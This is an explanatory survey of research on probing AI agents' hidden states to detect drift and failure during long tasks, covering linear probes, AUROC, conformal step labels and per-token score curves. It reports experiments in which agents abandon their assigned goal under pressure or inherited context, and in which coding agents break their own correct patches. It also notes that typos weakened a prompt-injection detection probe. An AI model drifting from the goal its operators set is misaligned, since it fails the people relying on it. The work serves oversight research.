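# Detecting when an AI agent's internal representations drift or lose coherence during long tasks

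## Hidden states in a long agent run, and four meanings of losing coherence

An agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a search or a file edit, receives the result, and chooses again. Developers use agents to repair software, answer research questions and handle customer requests, and one attempt can take dozens of actions. Some attempts go wrong well before they end. For example, the agent may settle on a misreading of the problem, overwrite correct work, or begin to pursue a goal other than the one in its instructions. Researchers have tried to detect such failures, mostly in work from 2025 and 2026, by recording the vectors of numbers that the model computes at each action and looking for measurable signs that the attempt is going wrong. Almost all of them study open models of modest size, since recording these vectors requires access to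 the model's weights, and their results may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

Here, a run is one attempt by one agent at one task. A step is one action and its result (sometimes called a turn or round), and a trajectory is the recorded sequence of steps.

### One step of a run

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. One of its bug reports is about how the web framework Django expands two-digit years in HTTP dates. Suppose an agent has taken twenty steps on this bug. Its context, the whole text that the model receives as input, then holds the general instructions, the bug report, and the twenty actions with their results, such as directory listings, file contents, and perhaps an error message. The program that runs the agent splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them to the model.

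The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to the vector at each position, based on that position and earlier ones. The vector at a given layer and position is a hidden state, and the running total that passes up through the layers is the residual stream. The model uses the top layer's vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. It outputs one token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure until it has written a complete command, such as one that replaces a few lines in Django's date-parsing file. Step 21 ends when the surrounding program executes the command and appends the output to the context.

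A run therefore produces many hidden states, and every study must choose which to keep. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, work mainly with Llama-3.1-70B, whose hidden states have 8,192 numbers each. They keep the hidden state at the last token the agent writes in a step, at every eighth layer. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, keep the hidden state at the last token of the user's message, before the agent has acted, at one intermediate layer. Change in hidden states can also mean different things. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) separates change between neighbouring tokens at one layer from change between neighbouring layers at one token. Work on agents mostly compares hidden states more coarsely, from one step to the next at a fixed layer.

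### What can drift when nothing is stored

A standard transformer, the architecture behind these models, keeps no private memory between steps. Its weights stay fixed during the run. What persists is the context, plus a cache of intermediate values that the model computed from the context and could compute again. Liang and colleagues write the dependence out. With c for the system prompt (the standing instructions), q for user messages, y for the model's outputs and a for the results of tool calls, the probability of a run's outputs is

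P(Y | c, A, Q) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ₊₁ | c, a≤ₜ, y≤ₜ, q≤ₜ)

A model's hidden states are computed from the text in its context. The model itself does not degrade over a long task, so "latent drift" can only mean that it computes something different because the text has grown or changed. For the same reason, a researcher can recover the hidden states afterwards by replaying a recorded trajectory through the model.

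The text can change by being summarised as well as by growing. *LUMINA* (2026) treats the lengthening history as itself a source of error and considers an agent that replaces the old history with a compact summary. The hidden state may jump after this replacement even though the agent has lost nothing it needs. Ordinary tool results also change the hidden state, and must do so for the agent to use them. A change therefore counts as drift only relative to a stated reference, such as the hidden states of successful runs or those at the start of the task.

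### Linear probes and AUROC

The basic instrument for getting information out of a hidden state is the linear probe, a small classifier that computes a weighted sum. For a hidden state h, it gives the probability of some property as

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and the logistic function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. To train the probe, a researcher collects hidden states with known labels, for example 1 for runs that later failed and 0 for the others, and adjusts w and b until p is high for states labeled 1 and low for states labeled 0. The model does not change. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trains such probes on an agent's hidden states at every step, with success or failure at that step as the label.

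Hidden states can contain information that a linear probe misses because a weighted sum does not capture it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the map of a small grid from an agent's hidden states. A linear probe identified 39.1% of the cells correctly, and a small neural network given the same vectors reached 75.7%. Even a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information, which is why *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) describes its own probing results as predictive rather than causal.

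Most studies measure how well a probe separates failures from successes by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Suppose a probe scores five runs. The two that failed get 0.9 and 0.4, and the three that succeeded get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a failed run with a successful one, and the failed run has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6). The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0. The AUROC measures only ranking, not how well an alarm works at a particular threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, this probe would catch one failure, miss the other and raise one false alarm. The AUROC also depends on which runs are compared. A pooled AUROC,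 computed over runs of many different tasks, can be high merely because the probe's scores track task difficulty. A within-task AUROC avoids this by comparing only runs of the same task by the same model.

### Four senses of lost coherence

Researchers use "coherence" to mean several different quantities. Four of them can be measured from hidden states, and a run can lose any one of these and still succeed.

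*Task readability* is how well a probe can recover the task, or the current goal, from the hidden state. The evidence suggests that losing it is, in at least some cases, part of normal work rather than forgetting, so a monitor that treated every loss as a fault would raise false alarms. In the grid experiment, Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, move through a maze towards a goal square, and compared hidden states from just before and just after the model's written reasoning. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while a decoder's accuracy in predicting the agent's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. They suggest that the reasoning reorganises the hidden state around the coming action. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes something similar in code generation. A sub-goal becomes decodable well before the model starts to carry it out, and the model then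 releases it, apparently so that it does not interfere with the next one.

An agent loses *agreement with the environment* when the probe still works but what it recovers is wrong. Arghal and colleagues computed the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with what the agent did. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were optimal on the decoded map (37.4% to 88.4% across conditions). They interpret this as a sign that many of the agent's errors come from a faulty picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The full maze was in the context the whole time, so the agent did not lack information. However, the probe also makes errors of its own. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of moves were optimal in the real maze but only 90.1% were optimal on the decoded map, so at least seven moves in a hundred were correct in the maze but wrong according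 to the map. A mismatch can therefore come from the probe or have no effect on what the agent does.

A related failure can be seen without a probe. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses "state drift" to describe an agent acting on outdated facts when the current ones are in its context. Language-model judges labeled the cases, and human annotators found less drift than the judges did.

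*Directional consistency* means that the hidden state keeps changing in a similar direction, whatever its content. If hₜ is the hidden state at step t, the displacement hₜ − hₜ₋₁ is the change that the step produced. Temporal curvature is the cosine of the angle between two successive displacements, which is positive when the changes continue in a similar direction and negative when they reverse. Liang and colleagues found a lower average in failed runs than in correct ones in all six combinations of task and model that they report, but the gaps were small, between 0.03 and 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. The typical value was below zero in most settings, though not in correct runs on a coding task, so some reversal is normal when an agent exchanges messages with a user or a database.

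The last quantity, *similarity across runs*, can only be measured by comparing several runs. Mehta and Datta ran an agent ten times on each question, with some randomness in its choices, and averaged the cosine similarity between the runs' hidden states at the same step. When similarity was higher, the runs were closer to each other in length, but the agent was not more likely to be right. Average similarity was 0.932 on questions where the agent was wrong but consistent and 0.903 on questions it mostly got right, a difference that chance could explain. Similarity also did not predict whether the runs would agree on an answer. Two runs may open different documents in a different order and still reach the same correct answer.

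An agent can also fail without any of these losses. If it lacks a piece of knowledge, it can hold on to its task, track its environment, proceed steadily and do the same thing on every attempt, and still be wrong.

### Behavioural evidence that agents drift

The main evidence that agents go astray during long runs comes from their behaviour. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that managed a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt gave a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies held, and the simulation then introduced a competing one. In one setting, the agent received news articles and stakeholder emails that favoured profit. In another, its instructions were to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to minimising emissions.

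Their main score is the share of the budget that goes into goal-aligned stocks in a baseline run without pressure, minus the share in the test run. If the baseline share is 80% and the test share is 60%, the drift is 0.2. If the test share is higher, the drift counts as zero. When the prompt stated the goal plainly, scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. A more emphatic prompt lowered them considerably. The temporary goal was harder to handle. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 time steps of profit-seeking, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, although it was slightly slow to sell them in the hardest conditions.

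Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift mostly fell to low levels, so distance from the original instruction explains little of it. When they kept the user messages but replaced the agent's past replies with noise, drift increased with the number of such replies. They conclude that agents tend to continue patterns of behaviour in their context, but call this evidence only suggestive. They make no claim about internal states, and their models date from 2024.

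*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, and found practically no drift over 30 steps of pressure. Each model then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 recovered reliably across the settings. The drift can only have reached the new model through the text, because its weights had not changed and it had taken no earlier steps. Wording may explain part of the effect, since GPT-5-mini followed its goal fully once the prompt included an explicit statement that existing holdings counted towards the budget. For coding agents, *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) identifies accumulated context as one of three factors behind drift, along with adversarial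 pressure and the model's own values.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, studied coding agents that nobody was pushing, unlike the agents in these experiments. They collected 16,758 trajectories from seven models and three agent programs. They compared each trajectory with the reference patch, the correction that the project's developers accepted, and checked whether the agent had opened the right files, read the right functions and edited them. (Columbia University's DAPLab also presents this framework on its *Coherence Collapse* benchmark page.) Among the more capable models, on two of the three agent programs, the agent had done all of this in 60 to 69% of failures on SWE-bench Verified and still produced an incorrect patch.

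They classified 914 such failures, from all seven models on one of the programs. They call the largest group, 39.7%, Coherence Collapse, in which the agent reaches the correct code and then abandons or breaks its own progress. The Django issue is in this group. GPT-5 found the right file, edited it twice in ways that dropped the needed logic, failed in two more attempts because the text it was trying to replace was no longer there, and finally submitted a change to an unrelated file. In five other runs, the agent wrote a patch identical to the reference, which passes the full test suite, and later destroyed it.

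Kim and colleagues find that Coherence Collapse is more common in longer runs, but long contexts may not be the main cause. Its share rises from 21.7% in the shortest quarter of trajectories to 63.7% in the longest. Nearly all of the rise comes from agents that make at least three edits to the correct file and keep none of them, and their runs may be long because the agents are struggling. Runs in which a nearly correct edit is later spoiled make up 10 to 11% of failures at every length. The category's overall share also depends on the thresholds that define it, with other choices giving between 36% and 56%, and a valid repair in a different place would count as a miss. The label describes edits, and the study recorded no hidden states, so it doesn't show whether this kind of collapse involves any of the four losses above.

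### Why look inside when there is a transcript

All of this drift showed up in text and actions, so the transcript is the obvious place to look. *Strained Coherence* (Pandya and colleagues, 2026), for instance, describes a signal that precedes failure in the execution trajectories of coding agents. What agents write about their goals can mislead. Several of the models that Menon and colleagues tested identified the correct goal and put new money into the right stocks, yet did not sell the wrong ones. In this case, the drift was still visible in the trades recorded in the transcript.

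The better argument for hidden states is that they exist before the agent acts and may help explain the action. Kim and colleagues could recognise a spoiled patch because they had the reference patch, which nobody has during a real task. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* tests whether the hidden state just before an action already indicates that the agent is about to need something from memory. The same wrong turn in a maze can come from a false picture of the maze or from a poor choice based on a correct one, and the move alone does not show which. A linear probe also takes less computation than a judge model, because it needs one multiplication for each number in a vector the model has already computed, whereas the judge has to read the transcript.

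However, the hidden state is computed from the transcript, so it contains no information about the environment that the text lacks. At most, it reveals what this particular model has made of the text. Any claim for an internal signal therefore needs a comparison with what the text alone provides, and the internal signal can do worse. In Mehta and Datta's data, similarity between the hidden states of repeated runs correlated at −0.35 with how much the runs varied in length, while word overlap between the passages the runs retrieved correlated at −0.63. After controlling for that overlap, Mehta and Datta found no significant association between hidden-state similarity and variation in length.

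## Probes that forecast failure from the current hidden state

A forecasting probe estimates, partway through a run, how likely the run is to fail. For example, it might take the hidden state at step 8 and compute the probability that the agent will not complete the task. It can use only the prefix, the part of the trajectory that exists at that point. Published AUROCs for such probes range from close to 0.5 to 0.99. Differences between agents and tasks account for some of this spread, but much of it may come from how researchers record the hidden states, what they count as a failing step and which runs they compare.

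### From a recorded run to a trained probe

Researchers first have to choose which token's hidden state the probe will read. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to stop hopeless runs early. It reads the last token of the agent's action, where the hidden state can reflect both the context and the action. Relying on a single position can be fragile. According to *Latent Undertow*, an ordinary typo in a message rotates the direction that a probe reads at that token by 43 to 56 degrees, although the effect falls below 15% within about ten tokens. Around three typos per message lowered a probe's detection rate for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the input) by 12 percentage points, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Combining several positions removed nearly all of the loss from a localised typo, but less of the loss when typos were spread out.

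Researchers usually choose a layer by training a probe at each one and keeping the layer whose probe has the highest AUROC. The best layer differs between models. Ruan and colleagues chose layer 14 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and layers 20 and 28 for two Qwen models. A layer can score highest partly by luck, so the final test should use runs that were not used to choose it.

The hidden states can come from the live run or from a replay of the recorded trajectory (also called teacher forcing). A replay has to match the original text exactly, so *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) replays the stored token IDs instead of re-tokenizing the text, which might split it differently. According to Ruan and colleagues, vLLM, a program for serving language models, can output the hidden states of chosen layers during a live run, but it has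 to write them to shared storage and currently cannot process long prompts in chunks at the same time.

Next, the researchers divide the runs into training and test sets. They usually have several runs of each task. Ruan and colleagues collected eight per task in TextCraft, a crafting game, and four per task in WebShop, a simulated online shop. If runs of the same task are in both sets, the probe can learn to identify the task and predict its usual outcome. Both studies keep all runs of a task in the same set. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* also tests its procedure with random noise and with shuffled labels, either of which should give an AUROC near 0.5, and with a feature that contains the outcome, which should give an AUROC near 1.

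Finally, researchers train either one probe per step or a single probe for all steps. Ruan and colleagues train one per step, using only the runs still going at that step. More than a third of their runs finish within two steps, so the later probes learn from fewer runs, and only from the longer ones. A single probe has more training data and can also use the sequence of steps. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), for example, the probe for a robot-control model is an LSTM, a network that carries a summary forward from one step to the next.

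A single probe, though, can predict the outcome from the step number. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes a run in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, in which the agent fails to put a cloth in a cabinet at step 9 and then repeats the same command more than thirty times until the run ends. Successful runs stop when the task is done, so most of the very late steps in such an environment come from failed runs. A probe that detects only context length would therefore appear to forecast failure well. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* guards against this by comparing its probes with a baseline that uses only the token position, its logarithm and the number of turns.

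### A failed run contains good steps

The simplest way to label a step is by the final outcome of its run, so every step of a failed run is labeled a failure. A probe trained on these labels estimates the chance that a run with a given hidden state will fail. This is a valid forecast, but it doesn't show whether the step itself was a mistake. In the run with the cloth, picking it up and cleaning it would both be labeled failures, although the task required them.

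Most steps in a failed run may be good. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to rate how relevant each turn of a failed run was to the failure. In ALFWorld, the models rated only 9.5% of turns as highly relevant, and the first of these came on average 69% of the way through. In AppWorld, where agents call the programming interfaces of simulated apps, the figures were 11.3% and 63%. Because models made these ratings in hindsight, the ratings are only a rough guide to where the runs went wrong.

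Baidya and colleagues then built a monitor that learns which turns matter. It gives each turn a risk score and a weight, and is trained so that the weighted sum predicts the outcome of the whole run. The monitor reads only text and the elapsed time. On ALFWorld, its best accuracy was 0.946, compared with 0.925 for a version that labeled every prefix with the final outcome. The improvement is small, and the simpler version's high score shows that text and elapsed time already predict outcomes well in this environment, so a hidden-state probe that scores well here may add little.

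Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, distinguished three kinds of failure that the final outcome alone does not separate. They studied single attempts at mathematics problems by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, not agents, and classified incorrect attempts by sampling many continuations from different points in each. In the first kind, the problem was beyond the model from the start. In the second, a correct answer stayed within reach throughout, but the model did not arrive at it. In the third, a correct answer was within reach until some step put it out of reach. They count an answer as out of reach when no more than 10% of continuations succeed from that point or any later one.

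The probe that Subhnil and colleagues trained on final outcomes had an AUROC of 0.81 at both model sizes. But at 8 billion parameters, it missed 81% of the failures in which a single step lost the answer, meaning that it gave the finished attempt at least a 50% chance of being correct. It missed 47% of the failures in which the answer had stayed within reach. This is a problem for a drift monitor, which should catch attempts that go well until a particular step. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as the frequency of sentences in which the model checks its work, had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.78. The hidden-state probe did better, but by less than the 0.05 margin the researchers had set in advance.

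The labels used to train a probe can change what it detects. A second probe, trained on the success rates of continuations from incorrect attempts, rated attempts lost at one step as slightly less likely to be correct than attempts where a correct answer had stayed within reach. The first probe ranked the two groups in the opposite order. The probes also differed in architecture and training schedule, so the labels may not be the only reason for the reversal.

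### Labelling steps by sampling continuations

Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, in *From Actions to Understanding*, apply the idea of sampled continuations to agents. One of their examples is an agent that has to place a roll of paper next to a toilet. It goes to the toilet and searches the shelves, as it should, but then tries to take the paper from a drawer that does not exist. To give each step its own score, they stop the run after that step and let the agent finish the task several times from there. The reward of step t is the average final reward of these N continuations:

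rₜ = (1/N) ∑ᵢ rᵢ

If four of five continuations succeed, the reward is 0.8. (Five is only an example because Kaur and colleagues do not state N.) At the last step, there is nothing left to sample, so the reward is the one the run received.

Such a score can capture how an agent's chance of success changes during a run, as an experiment in *ProAS* (2026) shows. The experiment returned to four points in a failed 50-step ALFWorld run, barred the action that the agent had originally chosen and sampled 50 continuations from each point. The agent succeeded in 24% of continuations from step 3, 16% from step 28, 10% from step 40 and none from step 47. It could still have completed the task for most of the run, even though every step would count as a failure if judged by the outcome. However, an agent at step 47 also has hardly any steps left, so a low reward late in a run may reflect the step limit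 as much as the quality of the agent's position.

Sampling also takes a lot of compute. Five continuations from each of 20 steps would add 100 partial runs for a single trajectory. Kaur and colleagues need these runs only to label the data, and the finished probe predicts from one hidden state.

A reward of 0.8 is still not a label. To convert rewards into labels, Kaur and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that measures how unusual a new case is by comparing it with a set of known cases, called the calibration set. They need two such sets, one of successful steps and one of failing steps. Each comparison uses a score α that is higher when the new step fits the set less well. For the successful steps the score is 1 − rₜ, and for the failing steps it is rₜ. With n steps in the calibration set, the p-value of the new step is

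p = (number of calibration steps with a score of at least α, plus 1) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means that few steps in the set are as unusual as the new one. The step counts as successful if its p-value is at least 0.1 against the successful steps and below 0.1 against the failing ones. It counts as failing if the reverse is true. Otherwise, it gets no label.

Suppose each calibration set has 19 steps. Among the successful steps, seven have a reward of 0.8 or less, one has a reward of 0.4 or less, and none has a reward of zero. Among the failing steps, none has a reward of 0.8 or more, and four have a reward of 0.4 or more. The results for three new steps would be as follows.

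| Reward of the new step | p-value against successful steps | p-value against failing steps | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8/20 = 0.40 | 1/20 = 0.05 | success |
| 0.4 | 2/20 = 0.10 | 5/20 = 0.25 | none |
| 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 20/20 = 1.00 | failure |

The method limits labelling errors without assuming any particular distribution of rewards. If a new successful step comes from the same distribution as the successful steps in the calibration set, its p-value falls below 0.1 at most 10% of the time. The rule therefore labels at most 10% of successful steps as failures and, by the same argument, at most 10% of failing steps as successes.

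These bounds limit the share of successful steps that are labeled "failure", not the share of "failure" labels that are wrong. With 100 successful steps and 10 failing ones, the rule could label 10 of the successful steps and all 10 of the failing ones "failure", and half of those labels would be wrong. The bounds also assume that new steps resemble the calibration steps, which is doubtful for types of task that the agent has never encountered.

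More basically, Kaur and colleagues do not explain how the calibration steps were labeled as successful or failing. If the labels came from the outcome of the run, the original problem would return, because the failing set would include good steps from failed runs.

### Accuracy of the step probes

Kaur and colleagues tested the method in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld on Llama-2-7B, an older open model that they had trained to imitate expert runs. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of school science, with tasks such as measuring a temperature or growing a plant. They used 60% of the training trajectories to train the agent and split the rest equally between calibration and probe training. They trained a separate probe for every layer and step. The table gives the range of accuracies across the four layers they report (8, 16, 24 and 32). It starts at step 2 because the ScienceWorld agent's first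 reply is always "OK".

| Step | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, unfamiliar tasks | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 3 | 93–100% | 92% | 85–90% |
| 4 | 100% | 93–100% | 60–75% |
| 5 | 100% | 94% | 65–85% |
| 6 | 100% | 92% | 60–80% |
| 7 | 83–92% | 73–80% | 60–80% |
| 8 | 91–100% | 75% | 75–90% |
| 9 | 91% | 75% | 70–80% |
| 10 | 100% | 50–100% | 75% |

They conclude that success and failure are linearly separable in the hidden states of such an agent. They attribute the lower accuracy on ALFWorld to its single reward at the end, whereas ScienceWorld gives partial credit for sub-goals. This is plausible because partial credit makes the average over a few continuations more informative.

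The probe's accuracy peaks at step 2, when the agent has hardly done anything that could go wrong. This is odd for a drift detector. A probe that only recognised hard tasks might produce the same pattern.

The percentages are also suspiciously coarse, which suggests that there were very few test cases. Kaur and colleagues do not give the number of cases per step, so the numbers here are inferred from their accuracies and F1 scores. (The F1 score combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds.) The F1 scores for familiar and unfamiliar tasks seem to have been swapped, as each set fits the other's accuracies much better than its own. For unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, the smallest numbers of cases that fit are 15 at step 7, four each at steps 8 and 9, and two at step 10. Multiples of these would also fit, but the accuracy is exactly 75%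 at all four layers at steps 8 and 9, which would be a strange coincidence in a large sample.

If there were only four cases at step 8, the F1 score of 0.86 means the probe labeled three cases of one class correctly and none of the other. A probe that gave every case the same label would have done at least as well.

The results for familiar tasks also seem to come from small samples. Their accuracies at steps 7 to 9 are consistent with 11 or 12 cases per step, although the test set contained 360 tasks. On ALFWorld, every accuracy is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with 20 cases. If there were 20, the lowest accuracy, 60%, would mean 12 correct answers. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 36% to 81%, and guessing could easily produce that result.

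Some of the cases may be missing because the labelling rule leaves ambiguous steps unlabelled. If the test includes only labelled steps, it measures accuracy on the clearest cases, but a monitor in use would have to judge all of them. The results are consistent with the claim that hidden states distinguish promising steps from hopeless ones early in a run, but they provide very little evidence about later steps, where drift would matter most.

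Kaur and colleagues also tried to improve the agent's performance with the directions they had found. They computed the difference between the hidden states of successful and failing runs and added a small multiple of it to the agent's hidden state at step 3, where the two groups begin to diverge. Accuracy on ScienceWorld rose by 1.1 percentage points, which would be about four tasks on a test set of 360. Sampling several attempts and keeping the best gained 2.8 points, and two methods that retrain the model gained 4.2 and 6.8, so Kaur and colleagues are too generous in calling their result competitive with methods that use more compute. They describe the result as preliminary, and they changed the hidden state only once per run.

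### Forecasting failure three steps ahead

*Goal-Drift Probes*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, reports the most striking accuracy. Its linear probes were trained on the residual stream of a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agent working in ALFWorld. They predicted that a run would fail three steps in advance with an AUROC of 0.989, far above a baseline that used only the agent's behaviour. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the agent, the AUROC was 0.97 to 0.98.

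The researchers were aware that the step number might explain this. They removed it from the hidden states by linear regression and tested the probes again, and the AUROC was still at least 0.939 at every layer. The usual way to do this is to fit a straight line for each number in the hidden state and keep only what the line does not explain:

h′ₜ = hₜ − (a + b·t)

Here t is the step number, and a and b are vectors chosen to make the remainder as small as possible. No weighted sum of the remaining numbers then has any linear correlation with the step number, but they can still contain it in other forms. Suppose runs last up to five steps, and one number in the hidden state is 1 at step 5 and 0 before it. The best straight line through these values is −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so the remainders are 0.2, 0, −0.2, −0.4 and 0.4. The remainder is still largest at step 5, so a linear probe can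 pick out that step perfectly even though the linear correlation with the step number has been removed.

This matters because the chance of failure in ALFWorld does not rise linearly with the step number. A run at step 12 is not much more likely to fail than one at step 10, but a run still going at step 45 almost certainly will. Hidden states could easily contain a signal for "very late" that survives the correction. A signal for context length may survive too, since context length can differ between runs at the same step. A stricter test would compare only runs that have reached the same step, as probes trained separately for each step do. The result of 0.939 rules out the simplest objection, that the probe tracks a steadily rising step count, but the probe could still be using these other signals.

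Ruan and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld, using 477 runs of 120 tasks. They trained a separate probe for each step, kept every task on one side of the split, and obtained an AUROC of 0.815. The two results are not fully comparable, because Ruan and colleagues predict failure from the first few steps, when less information is available. Still, an early warning in this environment would probably score closer to 0.815.

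The other tests in *Goal-Drift Probes* support the same conclusion. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.99 on types of task it had not seen in training. It fell to between 0.88 and 0.91 on two new collections of runs generated with different random seeds, and to between 0.88 and 0.90 on a separate part of ALFWorld with about 970 runs. Surprisingly, the probe did worse on new runs than on new types of task. One explanation is that the 0.989 depended partly on peculiarities of the original collection. The lower figures are still good, and they better estimate how the probe would do on new data.

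None of the headline results is a within-task AUROC, which is an important gap because the probes might be predicting failure from the task alone. They could also identify the agent's task from the hidden states, with a balanced accuracy of 83.4%. Testing on new types of task makes it less likely that the probe has memorised which tasks fail, but it could still be detecting something that hard tasks of different types have in common.

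The researchers also divided the failures into several modes and compared the directions the probes had learned for each. The cosine similarity between any two directions was at least 0.79, which they interpret as a single "about-to-fail" axis. But if each probe contrasted one failure mode with the same successful runs, that shared comparison group could also make the directions similar. Even if the axis is real, it would indicate that a run is likely to fail without indicating why. The probe in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* has a separate output for the type of failure, and the robot's correction depends on it. After a failed grasp, for instance, the correction moves the gripper sideways.

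The title *Goal-Drift Probes* also overstates what the probes forecast, which is only whether a run fails. Menon and colleagues use "goal drift" for agents that stop pursuing the goal they were given, and they mention the risk that an agent might mistake an intermediate goal, such as a thorough literature review, for the research project it was meant to serve. The agent that kept trying to put the cloth in the cabinet, for example, failed without ever giving up its goal.

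### Turning token scores into a curve

The forecasts described so far each use one hidden state per step. A probe can also score every token, which gives a curve over time. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied such curves in seven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Its probes predicted, during a single stretch of written reasoning, whether the final response would be harmful or a mathematical answer wrong. The results may not carry over to agents, but token-by-token scores from an agent will also be noisy.

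The raw curve is very noisy. When the probe read only the current token, its score changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. A running average is smoother but reacts less and less as the text grows. Chrabąszcz and colleagues therefore use a cumulative maximum. Their probe first converts each hidden state into a set of features. For each feature, it keeps the highest value so far:

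zₜ = max(z₁, z₂, …, zₜ)

A final linear layer then turns these maxima into a score. The method repeats this at several layers of the model and combines the results. For predicting harmful responses, the mean AUROC was 0.925 with the maximum, 0.913 with the average and 0.720 with the last token alone.

The poor result for the last token may be less of a problem than it seems for the agent studies, nearly all of which read a single position. Much of the weakness appeared when probes trained on artificial templates were used to score real reasoning. Probes trained on the models' own reasoning scored between 0.712 and 0.934 at the last token, depending on the model. The end of an action may also be a more stable place to read than an arbitrary word in the middle of a thought, although these experiments did not test that.

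This method uses each feature's maximum so far, so the probe's inputs never fall, but its score can. Suppose the probe has two features, one that indicates an error, with a weight of 2, and one that indicates a successful check, with a weight of −3. At the first token, their values are 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a score of 0.82 after the logistic function. At the second token, only the error feature changes, dropping to 0.2. This token alone would score 0.52, but the error feature's maximum is still 0.9, so the score stays at 0.82. At the third token, the check feature rises to 0.8, and the score falls to 0.35. The score therefore falls only when new evidence against failure appears, not when a sign of trouble fades.

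A simpler monitor might take the running maximum of the scores. In this example, it would stay at 0.82 for the rest of the run. The curve looks the same whether or not a run recovers, and whether the trouble lasted for a single odd token or a long period. It also tends to end higher in longer runs because they have more tokens. Failed runs are often longer, so this could make the monitor look better than it is.

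Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a second classifier on features of the curve's shape, such as its trend and volatility. One of the most useful features for mathematical errors was how often the curve crosses its own mean. A curve that only rises can do that just once, so this feature is informative only because the curve can also fall. For harmful responses, the shape helped most where the original probe was poor. In the 34 of 112 combinations of model, training data and test data where the probe's AUROC was below 0.70, the second classifier raised it by 0.217 on average. For mathematics, the gain was smaller, at 0.063, when the test used a category of problem that the classifier had not seen.

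Forecasts of mathematical errors were almost as good after 5% of the reasoning as at the end. Chrabąszcz and colleagues take this as evidence that instability appears almost immediately. But the classifier could mostly be detecting how hard the problem is, which the model can represent before it makes any mistake. Forecasts of harmful responses kept improving as the reasoning went on.

The cumulative maximum would have another weakness in an agent's run. Much of the context is text the agent did not write, such as error messages and file contents. If the probe also scored these tokens, an error message at step 4 could keep a feature high for the rest of the run, even if the agent fixed the problem at step 5. Restarting the maximum at each step would avoid this, but the curve would lose some of the stability that the maximum was meant to provide.

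## Probes that read what the agent represents about its task

Researchers can also train a probe to read a fact about the agent's present situation, such as whether the code it is editing currently passes its tests. The label comes from checking the environment at that step, so a good step in a failed run gets its own label, which avoids one problem with outcome labels. However, the probe's reading does not predict how the run will end. For example, an agent may break the code at step 20 as part of a repair that works by step 25.

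### Whether the code currently works

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, ran a simple coding agent with two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They collected 22,714 trajectories, up to ten per task, from SWE-bench Verified and the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which covers several programming languages. The median run had 52 steps but only two edits.

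After each edit, they saved the program and checked four properties. The table gives the AUROC of the best probe for each.

| Property | The label is 1 if | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formedness | the program parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Full correctness | the program passes the benchmark's tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
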